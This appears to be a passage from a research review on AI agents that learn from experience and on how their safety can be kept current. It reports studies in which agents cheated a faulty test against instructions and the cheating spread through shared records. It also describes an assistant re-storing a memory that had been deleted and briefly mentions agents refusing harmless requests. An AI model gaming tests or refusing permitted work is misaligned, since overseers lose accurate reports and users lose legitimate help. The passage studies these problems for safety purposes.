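Sharing experience can spread a bad lesson as easily as a good one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report that it was faulty. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna in most experiments.

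When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. One example was enough, so the agents learned as fast as requirement 8 specifies, but they learned the wrong lesson. However, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

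Agents also carried the habit of cheating to a new problem, but mainly within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In a separate experiment, cheating spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, but none of the agents cheated on the next problem.

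Catching the cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. When the cheat had been accepted, a later note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had accepted the cheat yet, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so other kinds of bad example may spread differently.

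### Why earlier safety tests stop applying

The result of a safety test may no longer apply if the agent later learns a lesson that changes its behaviour. With ten lessons that an agent may or may not have learned, there are 1,024 possible versions of it, and a lesson that is harmless alone may cause trouble when combined with another. If each car in a fleet learned separately, engineers could not assume that a test of one car applied to the rest.

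*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends storing each safety lesson with its source, the confidence it deserves and the conditions under which it applies. Before a lasting change takes effect, someone other than the system that proposed it should help evaluate it on both dangerous and ordinary tasks. Such checks take time, and some would prevent an agent from meeting requirement 8.

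### Trial periods for new lessons

Huang and Ma's system withholds uncertain lessons until they have enough support. A claim that the agent has directly confirmed, such as where a database stores order amounts, becomes available after the current batch of tasks. A broader claim becomes available only when supporting cases outnumber opposing ones by three.

The system did worse when it accepted every claim immediately than when it put every claim on trial. On a series of database tasks, those two versions scored 0.225 and 0.265, while the full system scored 0.281. The ranking was the same on the two other series tested.

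For rare situations, however, the delay is serious. Even if every encounter supports the lesson, the agent can't use it until the fourth, which comes three years after the first if the situation arises once a year. The system may not keep the lesson that long, because it deletes any claim that stays below its threshold for three batches in a row, or 15 tasks at the usual five per batch. An agent for rare situations would need a much longer trial, or would have to collect supporting cases from a fleet or a simulation.

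### Updates that engineers can undo

A reversible update takes little time up front, since the agent can use it immediately and engineers can restore the old version if it causes trouble. But someone has to notice the trouble, and restoring the software doesn't heal an injury or repair a broken robot.

Deleting a lesson may also not be enough to undo it. In *Safe Personal RSI*, researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. Eleven minutes later, the assistant had stored it again because the messages it came from were still there. The test did not use the system's more thorough method of removing memories.

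The report's main method tests a proposed change before adopting it. If the change fails, the method temporarily undoes parts of it to find the cause, tries to repair it, and keeps the old version if no repair passes. In a test with two deliberately risky changes to the instructions, the method rejected 20 of 21 attempts, and none of the 20 standard repairs it tried passed. This is good for safety, but it means the agent usually learned nothing from the update.

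### Retesting after every lesson

Retesting gives the strongest assurance, but it can take many trials. Ma and Wu compare an agent's old and new policies from the same starting conditions. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that an update has not reduced success by more than 5 percentage points on any of three tasks. If both policies have the same outcome in every pair of trials, 117 pairs per task are enough. A cruder method, which ignores how rarely the outcomes differ, needs 4,229.

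The number of runs required grows with experience. By the eighth update, with ten tasks to check, the better method needs 222 pairs of runs per task, or 4,440 runs in total.

Ma and Wu tested several rules on a simulated robot that learned eight pushing tasks in addition to two it already knew. Each check could use at most 2,000 runs.

| Rule for updates | Updates adopted | Final success rate | Success lost on old tasks (percentage points) |
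|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Train only on the new task, no check | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
| Also practise old tasks, no check | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Check with the better method | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Check with the cruder method | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |

The better check accepted no harmful updates, but it missed 60.4% of the opportunities for a useful one. Practising old tasks alongside the new one worked best here without any check. The simulator was very simple, though, and real tasks may interfere with each other more.

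Engineers can test familiar tasks in a depot or simulator, but those trials don't confirm a new response to a rare situation, and a few encounters without problems are too little evidence. A lesson needs more confirmation when a failure would do more harm, so an agent could adopt "slow down here" after one encounter but wait for a full test before adopting "it is safe to drive past." Extra caution can also cause problems, as the agents that refused harmless requests showed, but such mistakes are usually easier to correct.
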